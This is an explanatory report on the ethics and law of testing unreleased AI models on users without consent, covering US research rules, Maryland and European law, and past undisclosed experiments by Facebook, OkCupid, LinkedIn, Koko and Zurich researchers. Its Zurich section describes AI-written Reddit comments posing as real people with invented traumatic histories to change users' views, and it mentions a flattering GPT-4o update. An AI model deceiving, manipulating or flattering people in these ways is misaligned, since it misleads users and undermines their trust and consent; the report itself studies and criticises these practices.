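The same loophole applies to comparison sites. A site might collect votes only to rank models, then publish the votes and conversations as a dataset. Anyone could use that dataset to study how people in distress talk to chatbots, and no review board would have considered how the site obtained the conversations.

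### Does the rule cover the organisation?

The Common Rule applies to human subjects research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if it has adopted the rule (section 46.101). The rule covers the university site because of the grant. Many universities also require their boards to review all research on people, whoever funds it.

The federal rule does not require consent or review for the company site, because no federal agency supports or regulates the study. The company may ask the same questions, collect the same votes and publish the same papers as the university, so its study is still research in substance. For the same reason, the rule would not cover the internal test even if the company had designed it to produce general knowledge.

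Kaushik and colleagues describe the rule as applying to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. HHS describes its coverage more narrowly, as applying to research that the government supports. A federal contract for one project does not bring all of a company's product tests under the rule. Ghose's *An Overhaul for Human Research* reported that the government once proposed to cover any study at an institution that received government funding, even if a drug company paid for that study. The current rule contains no such provision.

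Companies can also come under the rule by working with others. If a federally funded university team helps design a chatbot company's experiment and talks to its users, the team's part needs review. If the team only receives anonymous records afterwards, its work may not involve human subjects. Whether a board reviews the experiment can therefore depend on how the work is divided, even though the users are treated the same either way.

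### Could the study be exempt?

A covered study can be exempt from most of the rule's requirements (section 46.104). A vote resembles a survey answer, and HHS exempts many surveys, interviews and observations of public behaviour. The exemption applies if the researchers record the answers so that others can't readily identify the participants, if disclosing the answers wouldn't harm them, or if an IRB does a limited review of the privacy protections.

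The survey exemption suits a site that only asks which of two fixed texts people prefer. A site for comparing AI models also gives visitors new answers to their own questions, which may affect what they do next. This arguably counts as an intervention, and the exemption covers only interactions. In guidance published by HHS (2017), an advisory committee directs researchers in this position to a separate exemption for "benign behavioral interventions".

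That exemption covers only adult subjects. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think people will find it offensive or embarrassing. HHS gives online games and puzzles as examples of such interventions. Under the official print of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the exemption applies only "if the subject prospectively agrees to the intervention and information collection". The researchers must also meet one of the three privacy conditions that apply to surveys.

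The university site could meet these conditions if it asked people to confirm that they were adults and agreed to take part. Each comparison takes a minute or two, and most are harmless. The advisory committee applies "brief" only to the intervention, so researchers may collect data for longer. Harmlessness is harder to guarantee with an unreleased model, because nobody knows in advance how it will answer. A site could reduce the risk by blocking medical questions or by testing each model before the public sees it.

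Hiding a model's name does not necessarily rule out the exemption. HHS allows the exemption for a study that deceives people about its nature or purpose if the researchers first tell them that they will be misled or left unaware of something, and they agree to take part. The voting page would probably meet this condition if it told visitors that some models are unreleased and that the site will hide which ones. Broad terms that visitors accept by browsing are a weaker basis for the exemption.

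The internal test would not qualify for the exemption even if the rule covered it. Users did not agree in advance, a month is not brief, and the company has not checked that its users are adults. The exemption also applies only to information that people give in spoken or written responses or on audio or video recordings, which excludes a log of return visits.

Researchers and regulators disagree slightly about who decides whether a study is exempt. Kaushik and colleagues write that an IRB has to certify every exemption. HHS requires an IRB to take part only in exemptions that depend on a limited review, although universities often require researchers to submit the others too. Under the federal text alone, the team behind a comparison site might decide for itself that its work needed no review.

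HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule that would exempt more "low-risk research activities" and simplify reviews of very small changes to approved studies. בליזובסקי (2026) pointed out in *ממשל טראמפ מתכנן הקלות בפיקוח על מחקרים בבני אדם* that the department had not published the wording of the new exemptions, so nobody could say which studies would qualify or who would decide. The revision could make matters easier for the university site, but it would change nothing for companies already outside the rule.

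### Could a board waive consent?

If the rule covers a study and no exemption applies, an IRB can still let researchers proceed without consent (section 46.116(f)). Under HHS's text, it must find that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the study with information that doesn't identify people;
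4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. the researchers will give people further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Research poses minimal risk if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily encounter "in daily life" or in routine examinations. A company could argue that talking to a chatbot is now part of daily life, but a board would have to ask whether an unreleased model adds to the ordinary risk. When boards weigh risks against benefits, HHS tells them to count only the risks that come from the research, not those patients would face anyway from their treatment. By analogy, a board would compare the new model with the one the user had chosen.

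The number of users also matters. Suppose a faulty model seriously harms one in every 100,000 people assigned to it. The risk to any one person may look small, but a test on ten million people would seriously harm about 100 of them. HHS defines minimal risk by the probability and size of the harm and does not explain how to treat a tiny risk spread over millions of people. This question was easier to overlook when studies had a few hundred subjects.

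The university would have trouble showing that its site needs a waiver, because it can put a notice above the voting box. The company has a better argument for its internal test, since people who know they have a new model may use it differently. But that is a reason to hide who has the new model, which the company could do while still disclosing the experiment. It could ask everyone in advance whether they were willing to receive unreleased models at times during the next month. A board can also approve consent that leaves out some of the usual information.

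The fourth condition would be harder to meet where customers had paid for a named model, as in the Codex case. They might have faced little risk of harm, but they had chosen one product and might have received another. The final condition amounts to a debriefing, which a company could easily provide by sending each user a message when the test ended.

The table carries each case through the whole sequence, including tests that no longer matter once it has left.

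| | University site | Company site | Internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | Yes | Yes | Usually not, so it leaves here |
| Is there a human subject? | Disputed for votes; yes if the researchers study the voters | Disputed for votes; yes if the company studies the voters | Yes, if the company measures how people behave |
| Does the rule cover it? | Yes, through the federal grant | No, so it leaves here | No |
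| Could it be exempt? | Probably, for adults who agree in advance; it may leave here | Probably, on the same conditions | No, because nobody agreed |
| Could a board waive consent? | Unlikely, because the site can easily ask | Unlikely, because the site can easily ask | Possibly for a short, low-risk test |

### What real projects reported

Researchers who publish chat data have mostly written about consent and said little about review boards. Chiang and colleagues write that Chatbot Arena users accepted terms of use before voting, and treat this as consent to publish the data. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses. They also obtained consent through the website's terms.

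Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked for consent more directly when collecting *WildChat*, another set of about a million conversations. They offered free access to ChatGPT to people who explicitly agreed to let them collect and share the chats. Lawyers at the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, reviewed the data before release. The lawyers were checking legal compliance on behalf of the institute, whereas an IRB has to consider the interests of the people in the study.

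None of the three papers appears to report an IRB's approval or a formal finding that the study was exempt. A board may still have considered the studies, since researchers sometimes leave such details out. These omissions are common in language-processing research. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 papers that used crowdworkers and appeared at three leading conferences in the field between 2015 and 2020, of which only 14 (2%) mentioned a board's review or an exemption. Researchers in human–computer interaction, a neighbouring field, commonly go to a board before they collect such data.

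WildChat also shows how easily a dataset can come to include information about people. It records each user's country or state and a hashed IP address, partly so that others can study how behaviour differs between regions. This information is about the users on almost any reading, including Kaushik and colleagues'.

### Maryland's wider law

HHS lets states protect research subjects further, and Maryland has done so since 2002. Its legislature acted after the state's highest court criticised a study that compared cheaper ways of reducing lead paint in Baltimore homes where young children lived. The resulting statute requires anyone who conducts research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, even where those regulations would not otherwise apply. Review boards must let anyone who asks inspect their meeting minutes, and the state's attorney general can ask a court to stop a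 violation.

In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), the law professor James Grimmelmann argued that Maryland's research law covers experiments by internet companies. The law uses the federal definitions of research and human subject but drops the requirement of federal involvement. On his reading of its plain wording, a private company that meets the definitions has to follow the same rules as a university. He and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry had already asked Maryland's attorney general to act against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid over experiments on their users.

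Maryland's legislators wrote "all research" into the statute, and the federal rule they borrowed has always covered social science too. This weakens one argument a company could make, that the legislators had medical studies in mind and placed the statute among the state's health laws. A company could also object that Grimmelmann's reading would bring in every opinion poll and market survey, but Maryland also borrowed the federal exemptions, which cover most surveys.

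The company has a better argument if it is based elsewhere. A business in California could argue that Maryland can't regulate an experiment run from California on users nationwide, because the US Constitution limits how far one state can burden trade in the others. About 1.8% of Americans live in Maryland, so a test on a million randomly chosen American accounts would include roughly 18,000 people there. The company would have to exclude them or follow Maryland's rules for them. No court appears to have decided whether the statute applies to an online product test.

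Even if Grimmelmann is right, Maryland's law would affect the three cases differently. The internal test would usually fall outside it because it isn't research. The company site would be covered but could probably use the exemption for adults who agree in advance. The law would matter most for a silent experiment that a company designs partly to publish, like Meta's test with the hearts. Such a study aims at general knowledge and measures the behaviour of people who have not agreed beforehand. If it included people in Maryland, the company would need a board either to approve a consent procedure or to waive consent.

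### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Neither the UK nor the EU has a single regulation equivalent to the Common Rule. British law requires an ethics committee's approval for clinical trials of medicines and for some research on adults who can't make their own decisions. Most other university studies go to a committee because the university or the funder requires it. A chatbot company that pays for its own test usually doesn't need a committee's approval, though data protection law applies whether or not the test counts as research.

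EU law requires ethical review for trials of medicines and leaves most other research to the member states. Some go further. Sweden's law on ethical review applies to companies as well as universities. It covers research that uses a method meant to affect people physically or mentally, carries an obvious risk of harming them, or uses sensitive personal data such as health information. A Swedish company that studied how an unreleased chatbot changed its users' moods might therefore need approval, if the work was scientific research and not just product testing.

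European academics often hold themselves to a stricter standard than companies do. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes software from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin that lets psychologists put a chatbot inside an online survey and assign participants to different models, much as a company does in an A/B test. The researchers write that psychologists must obtain an ethics committee's explicit approval if a study involves deception or withholds information about the use of an AI model. That wording could cover hiding which model is answering. Participants in these studies have also normally agreed to take part in research before the first message, unlike users in a silent test.

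## What happened after earlier undisclosed experiments on internet users?

Few of the rules on human research apply to a technology company's own tests, so companies have mainly had to worry about how the public would react if it found out about them, as it did in five well-known cases since 2012.

### Facebook's news feeds

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 English-language users. The news feed was the page where an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts to display. Facebook hid some posts containing a positive word from some users, and some posts containing a negative word from others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever the user loaded the feed, depending on the user's account number. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages.

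Facebook did not tell these users about the experiment. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, both then at Cornell University, published the results in the journal *PNAS* as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). They wrote that all users had accepted Facebook's data use policy when they opened an account, "constituting informed consent for this research".

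The effect on users' emotions was tiny. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. People who posted that week wrote about 200 words on average, so the drop in positive words amounts to about one word for every five people. Those who lost positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, a change that was easier to see.

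Kramer and colleagues argued that such small effects still matter on a network of Facebook's size, and mentioned the link between emotions and physical health. But if the effects were large enough to matter for public health, that was also a reason to ask people for consent before trying to make them sadder.

Cornell's review board did not review the experiment. It decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment "for internal purposes". Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for *PNAS*, understood this somewhat differently. She said the researchers' letter had described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset", according to Retraction Watch, a blog about problems in published research. Yet the two researchers at Cornell had helped to plan the experiment that their university did not review. The paper credits them and Kramer,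 a Facebook employee, with designing the study, and only Kramer with running it and analysing the data.

Researchers and journalists condemned the study within days of its publication. In the "Emotional Contagion" section of his textbook *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik identifies two main complaints: users had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms, and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the plan. *PNAS* requires its authors to follow the Common Rule. In "Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction", published in July 2014, editor-in-chief Inder Verma accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to do so, but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

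The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, also complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It argued that Facebook had deceived users because its data use policy in January 2012 did not mention research. The FTC never announced a penalty over the experiment.

### OkCupid's false match scores

While people were still arguing about Facebook, Christian Rudder, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, volunteered that his company also experimented on its users. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) described several experiments, one of which was much more deceptive than Facebook's. OkCupid calculates a percentage for each pair of users to predict how well they will get on. It told some pairs with a score of 30% that they were a 90% match, and some well-matched pairs that they were a bad match.

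OkCupid told users nothing during the experiment but sent them the correct match percentage afterwards. This was a form of debriefing, and more than Facebook's users got. However, Rudder said in an interview with Zwillich, *It's Not OK Cupid*, that the corrections went to every user who had sent a message under a false score. A person who saw a falsely low score and therefore never wrote to a good match may have lost the most, and may never have been told.

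People sent more first messages when OkCupid displayed a high match score, regardless of the true score. They were also more likely to exchange four messages, the company's measure of a real conversation. Rudder concluded that the suggestion alone made people like each other. One commenter objected that four messages might only show that people trusted the site enough to give a supposed match a chance. Rudder did not give the number of people involved or mention any outside review in his post.

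OkCupid co-founder Christian Rudder defended the experiments as normal, writing that anyone who uses the internet is "the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time". Fortune's *OkCupid we experiment on users too* (2014) reported his defense alongside the criticism of Facebook. *Why OKCupid sending users on bad dates was a good idea* (Dalton, 2014) noted that many users felt like lab rats while the company was unapologetic. Another commenter, who had run psychology experiments, thought that hiding photos or profile text was ordinary A/B testing but that showing a false score was lying. That distinction seems right, because a website has to choose some layout without knowing in advance which one is correct, but OkCupid had calculated a score it believed in and displayed a different one.

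Apart from Grimmelmann and Henry's request to Maryland's attorney general, OkCupid does not appear to have faced any official action.

### LinkedIn's suggested connections

LinkedIn's "People You May Know" tool suggests new contacts. In 2015 and 2019, the company randomly varied how many of the suggested people were close to a member's existing circle and how many were more distant. The 2015 tests had more than 4 million subjects, and the 2019 tests had more than 16 million.

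LinkedIn did not tell members that the tests were running, according to a *New York Times* article that Business Standard reprinted as *LinkedIn ran social experiments on over 20 million users for 5 years* (2022). According to a longer version in the NZ Herald, LinkedIn's privacy policy allowed it to use members' data for research on workplace trends, and another policy barred outside researchers from experimenting on members. Neither policy explicitly told members that LinkedIn itself might experiment on them. LinkedIn told the *Times* that it had answered its research questions "without any experimentation on members", but the published study called them "experimental subjects".

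The study, published in *Science* in 2022, tested a well-known sociological theory that people find jobs more often through acquaintances than through close friends. Recent studies without random assignment had suggested the reverse. In LinkedIn's experiments, moderately weak ties helped most. The chance that a member later joined a new contact's employer rose with the number of contacts they had in common, up to about ten, and then fell. People shown more moderately weak ties as suggested contacts were about twice as likely to get such a job as people shown more strong ties, though the chance was well under 1% for any single connection.

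The review board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) approved the study, which the researchers described as a retrospective analysis of experiments that LinkedIn had run to improve its product. They had the idea for the study only after the first wave of experiments, in 2015, so the board can't have approved that wave in advance.

Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, said that the tests may have given some members better access to jobs than others. Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn researcher and co-author, denied that anyone had been disadvantaged. Sinan Aral of MIT, who led the study, argued that the purpose was to learn which algorithm worked best and then give it to everyone. Aral's argument has some force, because nobody knew beforehand which suggestions would help, and the existing evidence was misleading. Rajkumar's claim is harder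 to accept if the study's findings are right, because some versions of the algorithm led to fewer of the useful connections, and at least one led members to make fewer new connections overall.

LinkedIn used the findings in a new tool that tells members when a contact is hiring, but at the time of the report, the study had not led it to change "People You May Know". *Science* said it had understood that the experiments followed LinkedIn's user agreements. The study led to no known official action.

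### Koko's messages of support

On Koko, a free mental health service, people in distress ask for support and other users reply. In October 2022, Koko let those replying ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft a message, which they could send, edit or reject. Koko supported about 4,000 people this way, sending some 30,000 messages written with the model's help.

People disagree about whether the recipients of Koko's AI-assisted messages knew that a machine had helped to write them. In January 2023, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that the approach had failed "once people learned" of the machine's role. Many readers concluded that Koko had concealed the AI from people seeking help. Morris then told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team (*A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*). He said that Koko had explained the bot when users joined, and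 that each message it helped to write carried a note saying it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". The newsletter article *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* nevertheless described the recipients as lacking "explicit knowledge or consent".

If Morris's later account is accurate, Koko disclosed the AI, but that alone would not have told people that the feature was experimental or given them a way to refuse it. Someone in an acute crisis might also pay little attention to a line about a bot.

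According to Morris, recipients rated messages written with AI significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and response times fell by half, to well under a minute. These ratings are weak evidence that the AI drafts were better, because helpers decided when to use the bot and could throw out its bad drafts, so the two sets of messages may have differed in other ways. Koko stopped the test after a few days because Morris and his team thought the messages felt sterile.

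No IRB reviewed the test, and none was required to. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reported that most of the more than 1,200 people who replied to Morris's original tweet were critical. It also quoted the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who said that people with mental health problems need clear consent and that an independent committee should review the disclosures. Morris at first argued that the test was exempt from informed consent requirements. He later said that Koko was looking into having a third-party board review changes to its product, according to an update in *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023).

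### The University of Zurich's comments on Reddit

The most recent of the five experiments took place on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people.

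According to their unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised treatment, another model first read up to 100 of the user's earlier posts and comments and guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The third treatment used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In every case the system wrote 16 replies, a model picked the best in a knock-out tournament, and an account posted it after at least ten minutes.

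Users did not know they were in an experiment or that an AI was writing to them, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts invented personal histories. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that one claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers wrote that one of them had reviewed every comment to prevent harm, so a researcher presumably read and approved these stories. The system's instructions for profiling users included the false statement that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

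The personalised AI replies won a delta (the forum's mark for a changed mind) 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those in the forum's own style 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but excluded those that users later deleted, which left 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 people said the AI had changed their minds. The gap between AI and human comments is large, but excluding more than half the posts makes its exact size uncertain. Profiling users seems to have added little, since the generic replies did almost as well.

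The draft says that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But the university told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. This advice was not binding. According to *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, but the researchers later switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

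The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025 and apologised for breaking the rules, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify doing so. They said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible. A field experiment can show something a laboratory experiment cannot, because participants in a laboratory know that someone is watching them. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. That method can measure how convincing a judge finds an argument, but not whether the argument makes someone give up a firm opinion. The moderators' better argument was that they would have refused permission if asked. The community's published rules already prohibited the experiment, so the researchers did more than skip an impractical step.

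The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication and apologise. Its ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but the university said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators made all this public in late April. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell worried that people would no longer trust the forum to be free of bots. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) included both reactions. That summer, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must inform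 them even of low risks (*The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025).

Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then voluntarily decided not to publish. They apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. A data protection official told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling and had to decide whether to investigate the university or individual researchers.

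### What caused the outrage

In all five cases, the experimenters themselves revealed what they had done, in a paper, a blog post, a series of tweets or a message to moderators. Reddit had removed some of the Zurich accounts for breaking its rules, but nobody at the company had realised they were part of an experiment. Since the experimenters disclosed all five, disclosure can't explain why people were furious about some and only mildly critical of others.

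| Experiment | Did it mislead users? | What it could affect | Were university researchers involved? | Main formal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | It left posts out without saying so | Mood | Yes | Expression of concern from the journal |
| OkCupid | Yes, with false scores | Dating | None mentioned | None known |
| LinkedIn | It changed suggestions without saying so | Job prospects | Yes | None known |
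| Koko | Disputed | Support for people in distress | None mentioned | None known |
| Zurich | Yes, with invented people | Opinions, including on traumatic subjects | Yes | Formal warning from the university |

Anger at these experiments tracked their emotional stakes more closely than their use of deception. Deception worsened the reaction to the Zurich experiment, but OkCupid also lied to its users and drew less anger than Facebook, which had only hidden posts. The Facebook study aimed to change people's moods, Koko dealt with people in distress, and some of the Zurich comments used invented stories of sexual abuse. LinkedIn's tests involved far more people and could have affected their income, yet caused much less anger. The size of the measured effect seems to have mattered little, since Facebook's was tiny.

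University involvement had more to do with the consequences of an experiment than with how angry people were. Koko's critics were angry even though no university was involved, but they had no journal or ethics committee to complain to. Critics of the Facebook and Zurich experiments could appeal to institutions that had promised to follow research ethics. LinkedIn's academic partners could point to a review board's approval, which may have protected them. Five cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since OkCupid's announcement came only a month after the Facebook scandal, when the public may have been less surprised.

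### What changed afterwards

None of the cases appears to have led to a binding rule on companies' experiments. In 2019 two US senators introduced the DETOUR Act, which would have required large online services to obtain informed consent for behavioural experiments and to set up independent review boards, but it did not become law. Some organisations made voluntary changes. Facebook set up an internal review process, and Zurich's ethics committee announced that it would consult online communities before approving such studies.

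Companies kept experimenting. LinkedIn ran its larger wave of tests five years after the Facebook scandal, and OpenAI openly describes A/B tests as a normal step before it updates ChatGPT. It is harder to tell whether companies became more secretive, because nobody can count unpublished experiments. *Bit by Bit* suggests that the criticism of Facebook may have unintentionally driven such research out of public view. That would be a rational response, since Facebook would have avoided the criticism if it had not published its experiment. Some companies still publish, however. LinkedIn did so in 2022, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, did so in 2025, when Han and colleagues described training a chatbot on users' heart reactions.

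The Zurich case had a similar result. The researchers withdrew their paper after the outcry, so the people who had unknowingly taken part did not even get a published finding in return. The moderators thought the withdrawal was right because publication would have rewarded the researchers and encouraged others to do the same. But losing a publication would not punish a company that tests products, since it can still use the results.

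### How tests of unreleased models compare

Silently routing users to an unreleased model resembles the Facebook and LinkedIn experiments in its design. In each case, the company randomly changes a service people already use, relies on its general terms for consent and measures how they respond. If the menu shows one model's name while another model answers, the test also resembles OkCupid's false scores, because the company displays information it knows is false. Arena, by contrast, tells visitors that it is hiding the models' names, so its voters are better informed than the subjects of any of these experiments, except perhaps Koko's.

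Tests of unreleased AI models usually have a less troubling purpose than these earlier experiments. Facebook tested whether it could shift people's emotions, and OkCupid gave people advice it believed to be bad. A company testing a candidate for its next model normally hopes that users will get better answers. Chatbot users also know that they are talking to a machine, whereas people on r/changemyview thought they were arguing with other people. A short test of a coding model is therefore probably easier to defend than most of the five cases.

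In one respect, though, an unreleased chatbot is riskier than these experiments, because it writes new text for each user and normally no person reads that text first. The company therefore doesn't know what each user will be told. Facebook could only hide posts that users' friends had already written, and LinkedIn could only suggest people who were already members. At Koko, a helper could correct or reject each draft, and at Zurich, a researcher reviewed each comment, even if the review was poor.

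## Is accepting the terms of service consent, and is consent needed?

No company can list in advance everything an unreleased chatbot might say, but people can still accept that risk if someone explains it. Informed consent requires explaining the purpose, foreseeable risks and alternatives, and the person must be free to refuse or to withdraw later. General terms of service and the three kinds of test meet these conditions to very different degrees.

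| | Accepting general terms | Voting on Arena | Choosing a stealth model | Silent routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Broad phrases about improving the service | Comparing models, some of them unreleased | Previewing a model for an anonymous company | No explanation |
| Foreseeable risks | General warnings about mistakes | No warning that an unfinished model may behave worse | The listing explains the use of data and calls the model a preview | No explanation |
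| Alternatives | Another company's product | Modes with named models | Other models on the same list | The user thinks they have already chosen a model |
| Refusing and withdrawing | Leave the service | Easy to stop, but Arena keeps the text | Easy to stop, but the anonymous company may keep the text | Impossible for a user who doesn't know about the test |

Accepting general terms of service falls short of informed consent mainly because the terms are vague about purpose. A programmer who accepted them two years ago could not have learned from them about a test the company planned last week. Facebook's researchers called acceptance of such a policy informed consent, but the journal that published their study later expressed concern about this.

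Hospitals often ask patients to let researchers keep their blood or records for studies that nobody has planned yet. The revised Common Rule allows this as "broad consent" if patients get a description of the kinds of research involved. The consent covers only the later use of stored samples and information, so it doesn't let researchers give the patient a new treatment. By analogy, a clear clause in a company's terms of service might justify studying old conversations, but it would be a weak basis for changing the model that answers new ones.

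Many people also don't know what the terms say. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg surveyed 157 American adults for *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*. About 95% had used a chatbot, and they averaged 6.7 out of 8 on a short quiz about AI. Yet 48% were unfamiliar with chatbots' privacy policies, and 22% did not know what happened to the data they typed in. The survey didn't ask about tests of new models, which users probably know even less about.

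Doctors testing a new drug tell volunteers that they can't foresee all its effects. An AI company could similarly warn users that it can't foresee every risk of a new model, and that it knows less about this model than about the one it may replace. Companies write about risk at great length when the law requires it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and he wants a second prospectus for the public.

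Barnes (2026) writes about the same filing in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, a headline that covers the company's customers in general. The headline is loosely true, since the first users of any new product discover some of its faults. But customers who choose a released model know its name and can often read its system card, the developer's published account of its safety tests and limits, while people whom a company silently moves to an unreleased model don't know its name and have no system card to read.

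American medical researchers can usually keep the data they collected before a person left a study. By that standard, Arena and OpenRouter would not fail the withdrawal condition just because they kept old votes and conversations, provided people knew when they joined that this data would be kept.

### What a blinded trial lets researchers hide

Users can consent to a trial without knowing which model they are using, just as patients in a blinded drug trial consent without knowing which treatment they will get. Before patients agree to join, researchers explain the two treatments, the chance of getting each one and the known risks. A chatbot company could similarly tell users that some requests over the next month may go to an unreleased model, and that it won't say which ones.

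Such a notice would not by itself bias the comparison between the two models, because if everyone in the test has read it, people with the old model are as likely to be suspicious as people with the new one. It could still make both groups' behaviour less typical of ordinary use. Some users would also guess which model they had from its speed or style, just as some patients guess their treatment from side effects.

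Medical practice gives less support for hiding the company. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, researchers should tell volunteers who is paying for a study and any conflicts of interest the researchers have. People who choose a stealth model agree to try an unidentified model without knowing which company is behind it, as Ox Alpha's users did until Z.ai identified itself.

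### Meyer's argument for testing without consent

Companies constantly change their products without asking users, and few people object in principle. The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer thinks it is inconsistent to accept this but object when a company compares two versions. Meyer (2015) argued that running an A/B test without consent is sometimes more ethical than following one's intuition and imposing version A on everyone. She uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to notice the risk, uncertainty and unequal power in an experiment but overlook them when a powerful organisation imposes an untested innovation on everyone.

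Her argument applies fairly directly to chatbots. A company may keep model A or replace it with model B for all its users. If it doesn't know which is better, giving B to some users at random exposes them to nothing that it couldn't have given them anyway. A test on 1% of ten million accounts would also expose only 100,000 people to any fault in B, while an immediate launch would expose all ten million. Meyer went further in her slides for a talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), writing that organisations with captive audiences, such as health systems and schools, often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

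Testing a model on a few people protects everyone else only if the company recognises the model's faults. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering GPT-4o update exposed some users to the flattery, and the company then launched the update for everyone, partly because of the test's results.

A silent test also differs from a launch because users get the new model without an announcement. When a company replaces its main model, it normally announces the new one, and customers can read about it, complain or leave. Meyer's comparison therefore works better for small updates under an unchanged name, which users might not hear about even at launch.

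Meyer gives a good reason to prefer a silent test to an untested launch, but a company could also run the same experiment on people who have agreed to it. To justify testing silently instead, the company would have to show that asking people is impractical or would ruin the results.

Asking users to take part can work on a large scale. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that the company invited users of its chatbot Claude to describe how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it, and that nearly 81,000 took part. If that many volunteers were split evenly between two models and sent 25 prompts each, each model would answer slightly over a million prompts, about the minimum for each version in Meta's experiment with the hearts.

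Fewer people might volunteer to try an untested model than to describe their hopes for AI, because trying the model is a bigger commitment. The volunteers would probably be more enthusiastic about AI than most users. Random assignment would still give a fair comparison among them, but the model they prefer may not suit other users.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

If the A/B illusion is common, public anger about silent tests is weaker evidence that the tests are wrong. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of the illusion, with 5,873 participants, across nine areas including health care, education and consumer products.

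In one of 16 studies, 679 people judged a hospital director's plan to reduce infections. Some read that he would print safety reminders on doctors' badges, others that he would hang up posters, and a third group that he would randomly assign patients to one method or the other and compare the results. Across the 16 studies, people often approved of giving everyone either of two untested policies but disapproved of an experiment comparing them, even when they had no reason to prefer one policy. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) argues that this is inconsistent, because any change Facebook makes is in effect an A/B test "in which one arm is never run".

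Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that the results could have a simpler explanation. If 10% of users can't stand a chatty model and a different 10% can't stand a terse one, each model alone would offend 10% of users, but 20% would have a reason to object to an experiment that might give them either. The average rating of an experiment can therefore be lower than that of either version, even if people don't dislike experiments themselves.

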